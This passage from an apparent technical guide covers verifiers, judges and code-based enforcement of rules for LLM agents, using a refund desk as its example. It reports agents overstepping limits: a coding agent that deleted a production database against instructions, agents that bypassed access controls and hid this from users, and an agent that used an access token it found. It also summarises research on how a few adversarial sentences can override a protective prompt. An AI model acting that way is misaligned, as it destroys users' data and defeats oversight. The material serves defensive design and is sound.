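Using several companies' models seems to follow naturally from this, but they share many errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

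n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

However many such judges a builder adds, this number can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The majority would have been right on about 94% if the judges had the same individual error patterns but were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

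Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings that the models share, since people disagree about many of these sentences. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a different task with fixed answers. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The models in the panel are no longer the newest, and the figure of two votes may not hold for every task.

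Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Errors correlated at 0.389 between companies and about 0.44 within one, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' results. A judge from another family avoids the extra leniency that a model shows towards its own errors, but both models may still have difficulty with the same cases. For most builders, one good judge from another family is worth paying for, but adding an eighth or ninth is a waste of money.

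### Rejecting good work

Verifiers can also be much too strict. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs that check whether a task has been completed correctly. The models saw only the instructions and environment that a worker would see. The researchers then ran the programs on hidden solutions to 222 tasks, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate cheats. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, with its programs rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones.

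In the records analysed in detail, at least 87.9% of each model's false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed. Another program identified office products using a list of keywords that didn't include headphones.

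The models had tested their programs, but poorly. In half of the 16 faulty programs that Yin and colleagues examined, the model had tried only valid solutions that happened to satisfy the mistaken condition. In the other half, no valid solution had passed, but the model submitted the program anyway. A builder should therefore run every new verifier on outputs known to be right, including some that differ in ways the requirements allow. Yin and colleagues also recommend this, though they did not measure how much it helps.

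A model that judges directly can also become too strict, especially when it reviews several steps at once. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) gave six models plans of one to eight actions to judge, set in an online shop and in a set of apps. Each plan had a correct version and one whose last action was wrong. The table gives the shop results for two of the models.

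| Actions shown | Llama-3.3-70B rejects wrong plan | Llama-3.3-70B rejects correct plan | Claude Opus 4.8 rejects wrong plan | Claude Opus 4.8 rejects correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 100% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

All six models separated wrong plans from correct ones best when given one or two actions. With eight actions, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected every plan, including the correct ones. A builder who looked only at wrong plans would miss this and conclude that longer reviews work better. The shop test had only 31 correct plans, so the individual rates are rough, but the trend is very strong.

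The main cause seems to be missing information. The judge reviewed the plans before any action had run, so it didn't have the results of the earlier actions. When given those results, Llama-3.3-70B rejected 29.0% of the correct eight-action plans, compared with 93.5% without them.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on what the builder asks it to write. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix. They cited requirements or unusual inputs that the task never mentioned, or runtime errors that would not occur. Farrag repeated the experiment with newer models and found a smaller effect. The false-reject rate rose from 10.6% to 16.0%, or from 3.7% to 5.9% after faulty labels were corrected. For one of the benchmarks, the original verification code had never run the tests. Farrag also found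 defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit of the labels, so some reviewers had been right to reject code labeled correct.

A longer review that asks for explanations and fixes may still be worthwhile. Farrag estimates that if 10 of 100 programs are faulty, it wrongly rejects about two more programs but produces 9.2 repairs that pass the tests.

### Where to place a check

Ro and colleagues tested which steps of a workflow most need checking by planting faults in one step at a time. In more than 15,000 runs, faults in the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step were the next most damaging. Later steps often corrected faults in the middle, where steps that combined several inputs were the most vulnerable. Their system, Sherlock, assigns checks in order of vulnerability until the budget runs out. It raised accuracy by an average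 of 18.3% over the same workflows without checks.

The early check mattered more in Singh and Pawar's pipeline, where later components never saw the company filings and couldn't correct a false figure. A builder should therefore check facts where they enter the system and outputs where they leave it. The steps in between often need no check if later components see the original material.

### Giving the verifier new evidence

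A check is most useful when it uses a source the worker did not, such as the shop's order record in the case of a refund desk.

A check that adds no new evidence can still help if checking an answer is easier than producing it. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in Sudoku, logic and mathematics than in factual questions. Anyone can confirm a finished Sudoku by checking its rows, columns and boxes, but confirming the capital of a country takes the same knowledge as naming it.

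A builder can sometimes replace a vague review with an easier question. Jin and colleagues compared the original answer with a second attempt, identified the smallest visible difference between them, and asked the model to look for that detail without showing it either answer. This check reversed the model's approval of 23.9% of the wrong answers it had accepted, but also of 12.1% of the right ones. Similarly, a builder could replace "Is this decision correct?" with "Does the letter give a date that can be read in two ways?"

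### What happens after a rejection

When a verifier rejects an output, the system can try again, repair the output, undo later work or ask a person. If it keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, the share of final outputs that are correct approaches the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Suppose 80% of a component's outputs are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, it accepts 76 correct ones and 8 wrong ones, so even unlimited retries can't raise the share of correct final outputs above 90.5%.

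False rejections affect this result too. If the same verifier accepted only half of the right outputs, the limit would be 83.3%. Han suggests that rejecting a right output only adds time when the system can try again, but in this calculation it also lowers accuracy.

Retries achieve little when the verifier misses the error. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, models reviewed and revised their answers over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the model had approved them. At most 5.9% ended up correct.

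If a judge repairs an output, the system should keep the original and apply the same tests to the new version. When Farrag's reviewers rightly rejected a faulty program, they fixed it 93.1% of the time, but some of their changes to correct programs introduced faults.

To save time, later steps can start while the check is still running. Sherlock does this, which cut running time by up to 48.7%, and goes back to the last verified output if the check changes the result substantially. This approach suits work that the system can discard, such as a draft reply. A payment has to wait until the check finishes, and code should enforce that wait.

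### Checks at the refund desk

The builder wants to measure verifiers on the checker's own mistakes, but eight mistakes are too few. The shop has 25,000 old letters that its staff have already decided on, and running the desk on them produces about 200 wrong decisions. The builder tests each verifier on these and on a sample of right decisions, then converts the resulting rates into results per 1,000 letters. The figures are illustrative.

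| Verifier | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Wrong decisions left | Right decisions sent to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 0 |
| Same model, same conversation | 85% | 0.5% | 6.8 | 5 |
| Same model, new call | 70% | 1% | 5.6 | 10 |
| Another company's model | 50% | 3% | 4.0 | 29 |
| Code that compares the facts with the order record | 35% | 1% | 2.8 | 10 |
| The code, then another company's model | 25% | 4% | 2.0 | 39 |

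The code does best on its own because it uses evidence that the checker lacks. It wrongly rejects a few decisions, such as when a customer asks for a partial refund and the amount doesn't match the order. Adding the other company's model helps less than its own rate suggests. Independent checks would let through 0.35 × 0.5, or 17.5%, of the errors, but the two together let through 25%.

The combination prevents 0.8 more wrong decisions per 1,000 letters than the code alone, but it also sends 29 more correct ones to staff. At three minutes per letter, staff spend almost an hour and a half on extra reading to prevent less than one mistake. The builder therefore runs the code on every letter and uses the second model only for approvals above 100 dollars, where a mistake is expensive.

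The code runs directly after the reader. If only the purchase date differs from the order record, the code replaces the date. If no order matches, the letter goes to the staff.

Code counts the words in each of the writer's replies and sends a reply that is too long back to the writer once, with the count. If the second version is also too long, a member of staff shortens it. For refunds that await approval, a separate model call receives only the reply and checks only whether it promises the money. If it finds a promise, the desk sends a standard letter instead, so the worst result of a false rejection is that the customer gets a less personal reply.

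## Enforcing rules in code rather than by prompt

The refund desk's executor requested no forbidden payment in 200 trials of the four-field handoff, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, repeated after every change of model or prompt. Even then, the result would hold only for letters like those in the trials. For a rule that protects the shop's money, the builder would like to know that the prompt rules out violations altogether, but the theory of prompting gives little reason to expect such a guarantee.

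### What a prompt can reach and what it can exclude

A model gives every possible next token v a score s(v), and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a standard formula:

P(v) = e^(s(v)/T) / Σ e^(s(w)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens w, and T is a setting that controls how random the choice is. A power of e is always above zero, so every token keeps some probability whatever the prompt contains, and the model can still write "I have approved your refund" even when instructed not to. Software can discard the least probable tokens, or always take the most probable one, but the customer's letter still affects how probable each token is.

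In *Taming AI Bots* (2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues treat a model as a system steered by prompts and ask which states it can reach. They conclude that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with a small probability, and that safe operation needs safeguards on both input and output.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, made the question measurable. Take a fixed text x and put a prompt u in front of it. An output y is reachable from x if some prompt u makes the model produce y when it always takes the most probable token. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of pairs (x, y) if

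Pr(no prompt of at most k tokens reaches y from x) ≤ ε

Bhargava and colleagues used an optimisation program to search for such prompts on three open models, with a single token as the target each time. With at most 10 prompt tokens, the search reached the token that actually came next in a Wikipedia passage more than 97% of the time, so ε was below 0.03 for this collection. When the target was one of the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probabilities, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn from the whole range of probabilities, it succeeded in 46% of cases with Falcon-7b. Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes turned one of the least probable tokens into the most probable. The true success rates may be higher, because a search can fail even when a suitable prompt exists.

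They also prove a limit for a single self-attention layer, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information. If the part of the fixed text's contribution to the layer's output that points away from the wanted output is larger than k·γ, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it. The number γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest allowed size of the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. A whole model has many layers with other parts between them, so builders can't yet use the theorem to show that no prompt will produce a particular sentence.

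These results may look encouraging, because they suggest that a suitable prompt exists for a great many outputs. But the shop needs a different kind of statement:

- Reachability means that, for this letter, some prompt makes the model produce the output.
- Enforcement means that this one prompt keeps the model from producing the output on every letter.

Each search found a prompt for one passage and one target, but the executor's prompt has to work for letters that nobody has written yet. Reachability is also a reason to doubt that a prompt can enforce a rule, because the customer puts text into the context too. If a few well-chosen tokens can make an improbable output the most probable one, some letter may make a forbidden payment the most probable output.

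### How a letter can outweigh a protective prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study enforcement more directly, with a framework called Behaviour Expectation Bounds. It scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and measures a model by the average score of what it produces after a given prompt. Its main assumption is that the model's distribution is a mixture:

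P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved part with weight α, and P₊ is a well-behaved part. The bad part's average score must be at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. The two parts must also differ enough for each new sentence to help tell them apart, and β is a lower bound on that difference.

Text in the context shifts the weights of the two parts. Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds in its favour by a factor of roughly e^β, so n such sentences raise the odds from about α to about α·e^(βn). The two parts are level when n reaches ln(1/α)/β. Wolf and colleagues prove that a suitable text of

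(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

sentences brings the average score below γ + ε. They estimate that ln(1/α) may lie between 18 and 30 for Llama models, and β between 5 and 20. With ln(1/α) at 18, which makes the bad part's weight about one in 66 million, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer would add fewer than two sentences.

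Another theorem covers a protective prompt placed before the user's text. Under further assumptions about how similar the two parts are, the length of text sufficient for an attack grows roughly in proportion to the length of the protective prompt. Lengthening the system prompt therefore doesn't make the model safe unless the system also limits how much the user can write. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only ln(n)/β sentences to that length, or about one sentence for 100 answers when β is 5. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, about three sentences changed the model's behaviour, and a protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

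The proof depends heavily on the mixture assumption. It assumes that part of the model behaves badly after every prompt, which is close to assuming that no instruction can influence that part. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such a part from a real model, so they trained a separate model as a stand-in. The theorems don't cover behaviour that training has removed completely, or how often ordinary letters contain the necessary sentences. Attacks on newer models may also need to be much longer. Still, none of this work gives the builder the proof the shop wants, that some prompt prevents an output on every input.

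### Matching the enforcement to the rule

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) classifies ways of enforcing rules by three properties. The rule may be concrete, such as a list of forbidden words, or fuzzy, such as a ban on hateful speech. Enforcement may be hard or soft, and it may act at different places in the system, such as inside the model or at a tool.

Concrete rules should have hard enforcement wherever a mechanism exists. Fuzzy rules usually get only soft enforcement because they have no exact test. Baracaldo's example of a fuzzy rule is preventing sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. Some systems fall between hard and soft enforcement. They split an instruction into small pieces, then verify the model's work on each piece and repeat it if necessary.

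It is a mistake to rely on a prompt alone to enforce a concrete rule that code could enforce. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and suggests that it is popular because it is easy, since any rule can go into a prompt. Including the rule in the prompt is still useful as guidance.

In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database, which holds a running application's live data, despite clear instructions to make no changes. Baracaldo attributes the loss to relying on a prompt when access control was available. If the agent had connected through a read-only account, the database would have rejected the deletion regardless of how the agent interpreted its instructions.

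Agents can overstep even when nobody attacks them. Baracaldo cites a study in which agents met simulated errors, such as a missing file, and took dangerous actions in 64.7% of runs, including bypassing access controls. In more than half of the dangerous runs, the agent never told the user what it had done. Better training makes such failures rarer, but Baracaldo counts even a well-trained model as only one layer of defence and advises against letting it guard itself.

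The refund desk's rules sort as follows:

| Rule | Definition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only within 30 days | Concrete | Hard: code compares the dates |
| Require approval above 200 dollars, adding up all refunds on an order | Concrete | Hard: code looks for a record of the approval |
| Never refund the same purchase twice | Concrete | Hard: code looks up earlier refunds |
| Keep replies within 120 words | Concrete | Hard: code counts the words and holds back long replies |
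| Do not promise a refund that awaits approval | Fuzzy | Soft: a model checks the reply |
| Pass on letters that mention an injury | Fuzzy | Soft detection, then a hard stop |
| Write courteously | Fuzzy | Soft: the writer's default behaviour |

Code can sometimes strictly enforce a fuzzy rule if the shop gives something up. No program can recognise every way of making a promise, but code could send a fixed letter whenever an approval is missing, so that no model writes to the customer in those cases. The shop prefers to keep personal replies and accept a small risk of an unapproved promise. A model has to recognise that "the kettle got my hand" describes an injury, but once it has marked the letter, code can block the payment until a member of staff has read the letter.

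### A check in front of the payment tool

Security engineers have long used a standard set of components to enforce rules in code, and Baracaldo recommends the same components for language-model systems. An enforcement point intercepts an action and sends it to a decision point, which checks whether the rules allow it. An information point stores the rules separately, so the organization can change a rule without rewriting the application.

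At the refund desk, the enforcement point is the function that carries out the executor's tool call. The executor supplies the letter, the order, the item and the amount. The code then takes every other fact from the shop's own records, ignoring whatever the models have written about dates or approvals:

```
function request_refund(letter_id, order_id, item_id, amount):
    lock order_id until this function ends
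    letter = letters.find(letter_id)
    order  = orders.find(order_id)
    item   = order.find(item_id)

    if any record is missing:
        return hold("record not found")
    if amount <= 0 or amount > item.price:
        return refuse("wrong amount")
    if refunds.exist(order_id, item_id):
        return refuse("already refunded")
    if days_between(order.date, letter.date) > 30:
        return refuse("outside the refund window")

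    total = refunds.sum(order_id) + amount
    if total > 200 and not approvals.match(order_id, item_id, amount):
        return hold("manager's approval missing")

    refunds.record(order_id, item_id, amount)
    pay(order.payment_account, amount)
    return paid
```

For the 240-dollar coffee machine, the code locates the order, counts 25 days and finds no earlier refund. The total exceeds 200 dollars and no approval is on file, so the code puts the case in the manager's queue and returns the reason to the executor. It does this whether the executor misread the handoff, overlooked it or never received it.

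The code adds up the refunds on an order because a check that considers each payment separately is easy to get around. If an order contains two lamps at 150 dollars each, the code refunds one and holds the refund for the other. The lock prevents two letters about the same order from passing the check at the same time. The code records each refund before paying it, so a crash between the two steps leaves the customer waiting for money, which staff can fix, instead of causing a second payment.

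An approval counts only if a manager has entered it under a personal login for this item and this amount. If the executor could write to the approvals table, the check would again depend on a model. The executor could also bypass the check if it had another way to make payments, so only this function should have the password for the payment service. An agent may well use a password it finds, as one did in a recent comparison of written rules with a gate in code.

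### Rules in the prompt compared with rules in code

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested coding agents with and without a 278-word file of rules, with their usual permission prompts turned off. Three of the agents met tempting shortcuts, such as a forbidden web address or a destructive command. When a gate was in place to block these requests, agents attempted them in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it. All five attempts came from one agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, and the gate stopped every request. In all five runs without the rules, the same agent used an access token it had found among the project's files. With no gate, and with a neutral text in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs.

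Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the agents with the rules file always had the gate as well when they met a web boundary, so the study can't show whether the file changed their behaviour there. It does show that written rules can do harm. Two rules in the file clashed on the test tasks because one required an extra safeguard in the code and the other forbade adding anything the task didn't require. Three agents followed the task. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, added the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

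Putting rules in a prompt can reduce violations by one model and increase them by another. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses et al., 2026) tested two models on 200 real incidents from the security centre of a financial-sector organisation. The models drafted a response to each incident by choosing from five actions. Two of these, cutting a computer off from the network and restoring it, needed approval. Adding the rules to the prompt lowered the share of plans with an unapproved action from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

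The study doesn't establish the reason. Naming the restricted actions in the rules may have made the models more likely to choose them, just as banning a word can make a model more likely to use it. The models also had to answer with only a list of actions, so they couldn't add a condition such as "restore this computer once a manager agrees".

A program then removed 466 unapproved actions from the plans, which brought violations close to zero. This was expected, because the same rules defined the violations and determined what the program removed. Barbieri and colleagues add that every plan kept all the actions it shared with the human analysts' response. But the analysts had taken none of the 466 removed actions, so removing them could not have reduced this overlap. The more useful result is that the program had the same effect on both models' plans, while the prompt had opposite effects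 on them.

Sometimes a prompt fails because the model lacks the facts it needs to apply the rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an office assistant whose user asks it to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files is a staffing plan that only managers and the personnel department may read, but nothing in the assistant's context shows this. Wu and Gong built 60 such cases and 60 harmless ones, then tested five models on them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using a prompt that told the models to be proactive.

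The models broke the policy in 95.3% of the risky cases. When the prompt also gave the general rules, but still no facts about particular files or people, they broke it in 40.7% of them. With the rules in the prompt, the rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for the small model GPT-5.4 nano.

Wu and Gong then ran a checker called Sentinel on the recorded runs. It stores the missing facts in a map of people, files and permissions. For each outgoing message, it uses a copy of the map to work out who would receive which information, and checks the result against seven rules. It also records what the agent has read. For example, an agent can read a brochure for partners and then a confidential financial report without breaking a rule, but Sentinel blocks it from sending a summary of both to someone outside the company. Sentinel caught 267 of 304 violations (88%) and wrongly stopped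 five harmless runs.

The comparison between prompts and code was unequal because Sentinel had facts that the models lacked. Wu and Gong didn't test how well the models would have done with the same facts. Much of the payment function's advantage at the refund desk also comes from having the order record. A model with that record would still be likely, but not certain, to apply the rule.

### Rules about the order of actions

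Some rules concern a sequence of actions. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write them in temporal logic, which has operators such as G for "always" and F for "now or later". For example,

G(search → F cite)

means that a citation must follow every search at some point. Before each tool call, code can test such rules against the record of the run so far, with the proposed call added at the end.

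Code can enforce "no payment before approval" by blocking any payment that lacks an approval. Blocking doesn't work for a rule that the agent must add a citation, since the agent could still add it at any time before the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez leave such rules to a check after the run, which can report a violation but can't prevent it. A builder who wants hard enforcement can often rephrase the rule. For example, "record every refund eventually" can become "do not pay a refund before recording it", which is the order the payment function uses.

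Elkoussy and Perez tested seven open models on artificial tasks with long sequences of simple calculations. In one version, the code blocked a call that broke a rule and sent a warning, but let the same call through if the model repeated it. In the other, it ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. The scores give the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied:

| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | End the run |
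|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning helped five models and slightly hurt the two that had done best without it. Ending the run scored lower than the warning for six of the seven models, and lower than no enforcement for three of them, because a stopped agent can't correct its mistake. Blocking with a warning is still soft enforcement, since a model that persists can go ahead, although few did.

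The payment function has the advantages of both. It refuses a forbidden payment however often the executor repeats the request, but it returns the reason and lets the run continue, so the desk can still tell the customer what will happen next. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping a process halfway can itself cause harm. If the desk halted after paying but before recording the refund, the next letter about the same item might lead to a second payment.

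### Rules without a ready-made control

Many products already include some hard controls, but these controls can enforce few written rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which the agent Claude Code reads. Claude Code has a `deny` setting that blocks a command before it runs, along with other controls that need no programming. A language model identified 870 security rules in the files. Yan estimates that 4.4% of these rules had a matching control under a strict standard, which required the control to cover the whole rule, including all its conditions. Under looser standards, the figure was between 14% and 17%.

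The `deny` setting fully enforces "Do not run rails credentials" because it can match that command. It can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because the built-in controls match commands and file paths, not the contents of a commit. It also can't enforce a rule to run `npm publish` only when cutting a release. It can match the command but can't detect whether a release is being cut, so it would have to block every publication or none.

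Some of the remaining 95.6% may still be enforceable, since Yan counted a rule as unmatched even if a short script could check it. The search also found only about two thirds of the security rules in the 50 files that a person read in full. For a builder, it matters more that nothing in a file shows which sentences are backed by a control. Words such as "never" and "must" were not a reliable guide. Someone who adds a rule may therefore think the agent cannot break it when nothing enforces it.

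### Errors in translating rules into code

Several tools are designed to close this gap automatically. ContextCov, which Yan mentions, generates checks from coding agents' instruction files. In Conseca, a system that Baracaldo describes, a language model writes a policy for each situation and ordinary code enforces it. The model may write a wrong policy, which the code will enforce as strictly as a correct one.

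People also make mistakes when they translate rules into code. Wu and Gong attribute 24 of Sentinel's 37 missed violations to special cases that their rules didn't capture. A mistake in code affects every case of the same kind, but a tester can reproduce it every time, and a correction stays in effect.

### What the checker can't see or judge

A correct rule can still miss violations if the data it relies on is wrong or incomplete. Wu and Gong randomly deleted entries from Sentinel's map and measured the share of violations it still caught. In this test, Sentinel caught every violation with the complete map, 86.8% on average with 90% of the entries, and 51.6% with half of them. Some entries mattered more than others, and removing a single well-connected contact lowered that share by 23.3 points. Builders should therefore start by making sure the most heavily used records are complete.

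The refund desk has such a gap because the shop's table of refunds may not show that a customer has already got the money back through their bank. If it doesn't, the payment function will pay the customer again. Improving the rule would not prevent this, so the shop has to import the bank's records or accept the loss.

Other questions can't be settled by checking a record. Whether a lamp arrived broken depends on the customer's account and perhaps a photograph, and somebody has to judge how believable they are. Code can't make this judgement, but it can limit the loss from a bad one. The desk can't pay out more than 200 dollars on an order without a manager's approval, however convincing the story is.

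Hard rules also block work that everyone would want to allow. Security engineers have long addressed this with emergency exceptions. In Baracaldo's hospital example, only the responsible physician can normally open a patient's chart, but another doctor can open it in an emergency to save the patient's life. Only a person with the right authority should be able to invoke such an exception. If the executor could declare an emergency, a sufficiently dramatic letter might cause it to do so.

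### The payment check in use

The builder replays the shop's 25,000 old letters with real payments switched off and the records set back to each letter's date. The figures are illustrative.

| Version | Payments that break one of the three payment rules | Other wrong payments | Legitimate refunds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompts only | 18 | 21 | 0 |
| Payment function, first version | 0 | 21 | 310 |
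| Payment function, corrected | 0 | 21 | 12 |

The first version counted the 30 days until the desk handled the letter, so it rejected customers who had written in time. The corrected version uses the date of the letter. Most of the 12 refunds it still stops are for customers whom the shop had promised extra time by telephone, and there is no record of those promises. A manager can release these refunds, and the code stores the manager's name and reason.

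The zeros in the table are more dependable than the executor's clean record in 200 trials because they follow from the code. They will hold for a different model or an unusual letter, as long as the records are correct and there is no other way to reach the payment service. The 21 other wrong payments remain because avoiding them takes judgement, mostly about damaged goods.

The builder also leaves the three rules in the prompts. Without them, the checker would approve more refunds that the payment function then blocks, and the writer would announce some of those refunds to customers before they were blocked.

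## Testing whether the system obeys

Code in front of the payment tool now enforces three of the refund desk's rules. The other rules still depend on models, and the code may also contain mistakes. Its first version counted the 30 days to the wrong date. The builder has to test the whole desk. For each requirement, the builder writes a check, decides which letters it applies to, runs the desk on those letters repeatedly, and traces each failure to the component that caused it.

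### Checking what the system did

Checking only the desk's replies isn't enough, because "We have refunded your kettle" looks fine even if no payment went out. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, therefore judged agents mainly by the records they left behind. They built 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim, and started every run from a fresh copy of the company's databases. A simulated user made a request and gave further facts only when the agent asked. Afterwards, a program compared the databases with the required result, and the run failed if any change was wrong, missing or unnecessary.

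On average, in 79.9% of the failures, the agent did not recover from a tool error or a failed lookup, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10.3%, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state.

Tests need a separate check for unnecessary actions. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* tested models on customer service at a bank, and many did what the customer needed but then took an unnecessary action, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) checked for forbidden actions in 165 of its 555 tasks. Agents passed all these checks in 84.8% to 95.2% of those tasks, depending on the model, so even the best one did something forbidden in about one task in twenty.

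In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that tests rarely cover boundary cases, attacks, or failures that develop over several tool calls. At the refund desk, the boundary cases include purchases made exactly 30 or 31 days before the letter and refunds of exactly 200 dollars.

The checks can also be wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns of known faults in 24 of the benchmark's 50 tasks, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. A builder should therefore read a failed case before changing any prompt. Reading some passing cases is also worthwhile because a violation that no check covers will pass, as *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) notes.

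### Which cases a check applies to

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, tried to turn coding agents' written instructions into checks on a large scale. They collected 621 versions of instruction files from public projects and 6,541 commits (saved sets of code changes) that agents had made in those projects. Many instructions dropped out before the researchers could measure anything:

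| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidate instructions | 14,902 |
| Stated explicitly | 10,324 |
| Also describe a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Also leave a trace in the files | 6,552 |
| Have an accepted checking script | 4,123 |
| Apply to at least one commit | 2,053 |

The instruction "Run the linter" is clear and concrete, but the finished files don't show whether the agent ran the linter, a tool that checks code for careless errors. Developers can avoid this problem by logging every tool call.

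For each of the 6,552 observable instructions, a language model wrote ten scripts and ten pairs of invented commits. One commit in each pair obeyed the instruction and the other broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and a second script gave largely the same results.

Most of the accepted scripts had a weakness that Voria and colleagues call empty compliance. They searched for a violation and reported compliance if they found none, even when the instruction had nothing to do with the commit. For example, a rule about naming Python functions would count as followed in a commit that changed only a settings file. When run on commits without relevant files, 62.3% of the scripts reported compliance. The researchers therefore ran each script only on commits that touched a relevant type of file, which removes most such cases but not all.

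Empty compliance can badly distort results at the refund desk. Suppose 10% of letters ask for a refund that still needs approval, and the writer wrongly promises the money in 12% of those. Compliance with the rule against such promises is then 98.8% across all letters, but 88% across the letters to which the rule applies.

### Rules that agents always or never follow

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. They always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the other 8.3%.

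Small samples exaggerate this split. The median instruction applied to only three commits, and 26.3% applied to just one, where the compliance rate can only be 0% or 100%. If an agent follows a rule 80% of the time and its commits are independent, it has a 52% chance of following the rule in all of three commits or in none. With five commits, the chance falls to 33%. But among instructions with at least five applicable commits, agents still followed 86.2% either every time or never, so small samples can't be the whole explanation.

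Faulty scripts probably explain some of the rest. One of the researchers checked 94 accepted scripts by hand and found that only 71.3% were correct. The most common fault was treating an example in an instruction, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. A script with this fault could report a violation every time, whatever the agent did. The scripts also examined whole files instead of the changes, so they could count an old violation against an agent in every commit that touched the file. Empty compliance pushes the rates in the opposite direction, and the net effect is unknown.

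The study also didn't compare these agents with agents that lacked the instructions, so some of the compliance may be what they would have done anyway. Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often (63.6%) than instructions about testing (49.2%), and this difference held up regardless of how many commits the researchers required.

Because the agent always follows some rules and ignores others, a builder who checks only a handful learns little about the rest. A reviewer who happens to pick five that it always follows will miss the ones it ignores.

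### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose two versions of the refund desk each handle 90% of letters correctly. Version A always fails on the same tenth of the letters, such as those in a foreign currency. Version B has a 10% chance of failing on any letter. A single run per letter can't distinguish them, but eight can:

| Version | Success in one run | At least one success in eight | Success in all eight |
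|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. For version B, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Version A's failures have a common cause that the builder can look for, and retrying won't fix them. Version B's failures are unpredictable, but a second attempt usually succeeds, so a good verifier can catch and repair most of them.

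Each real letter goes through the desk only once, so customers experience the 90% in either case. The builder needs pass^k to judge whether a letter that passed the test today will pass again tomorrow.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives a way to estimate pass@k from n runs of a task, of which s succeeded. It counts how many sets of k runs contain at least one success. The same counting gives an estimate for pass^k:

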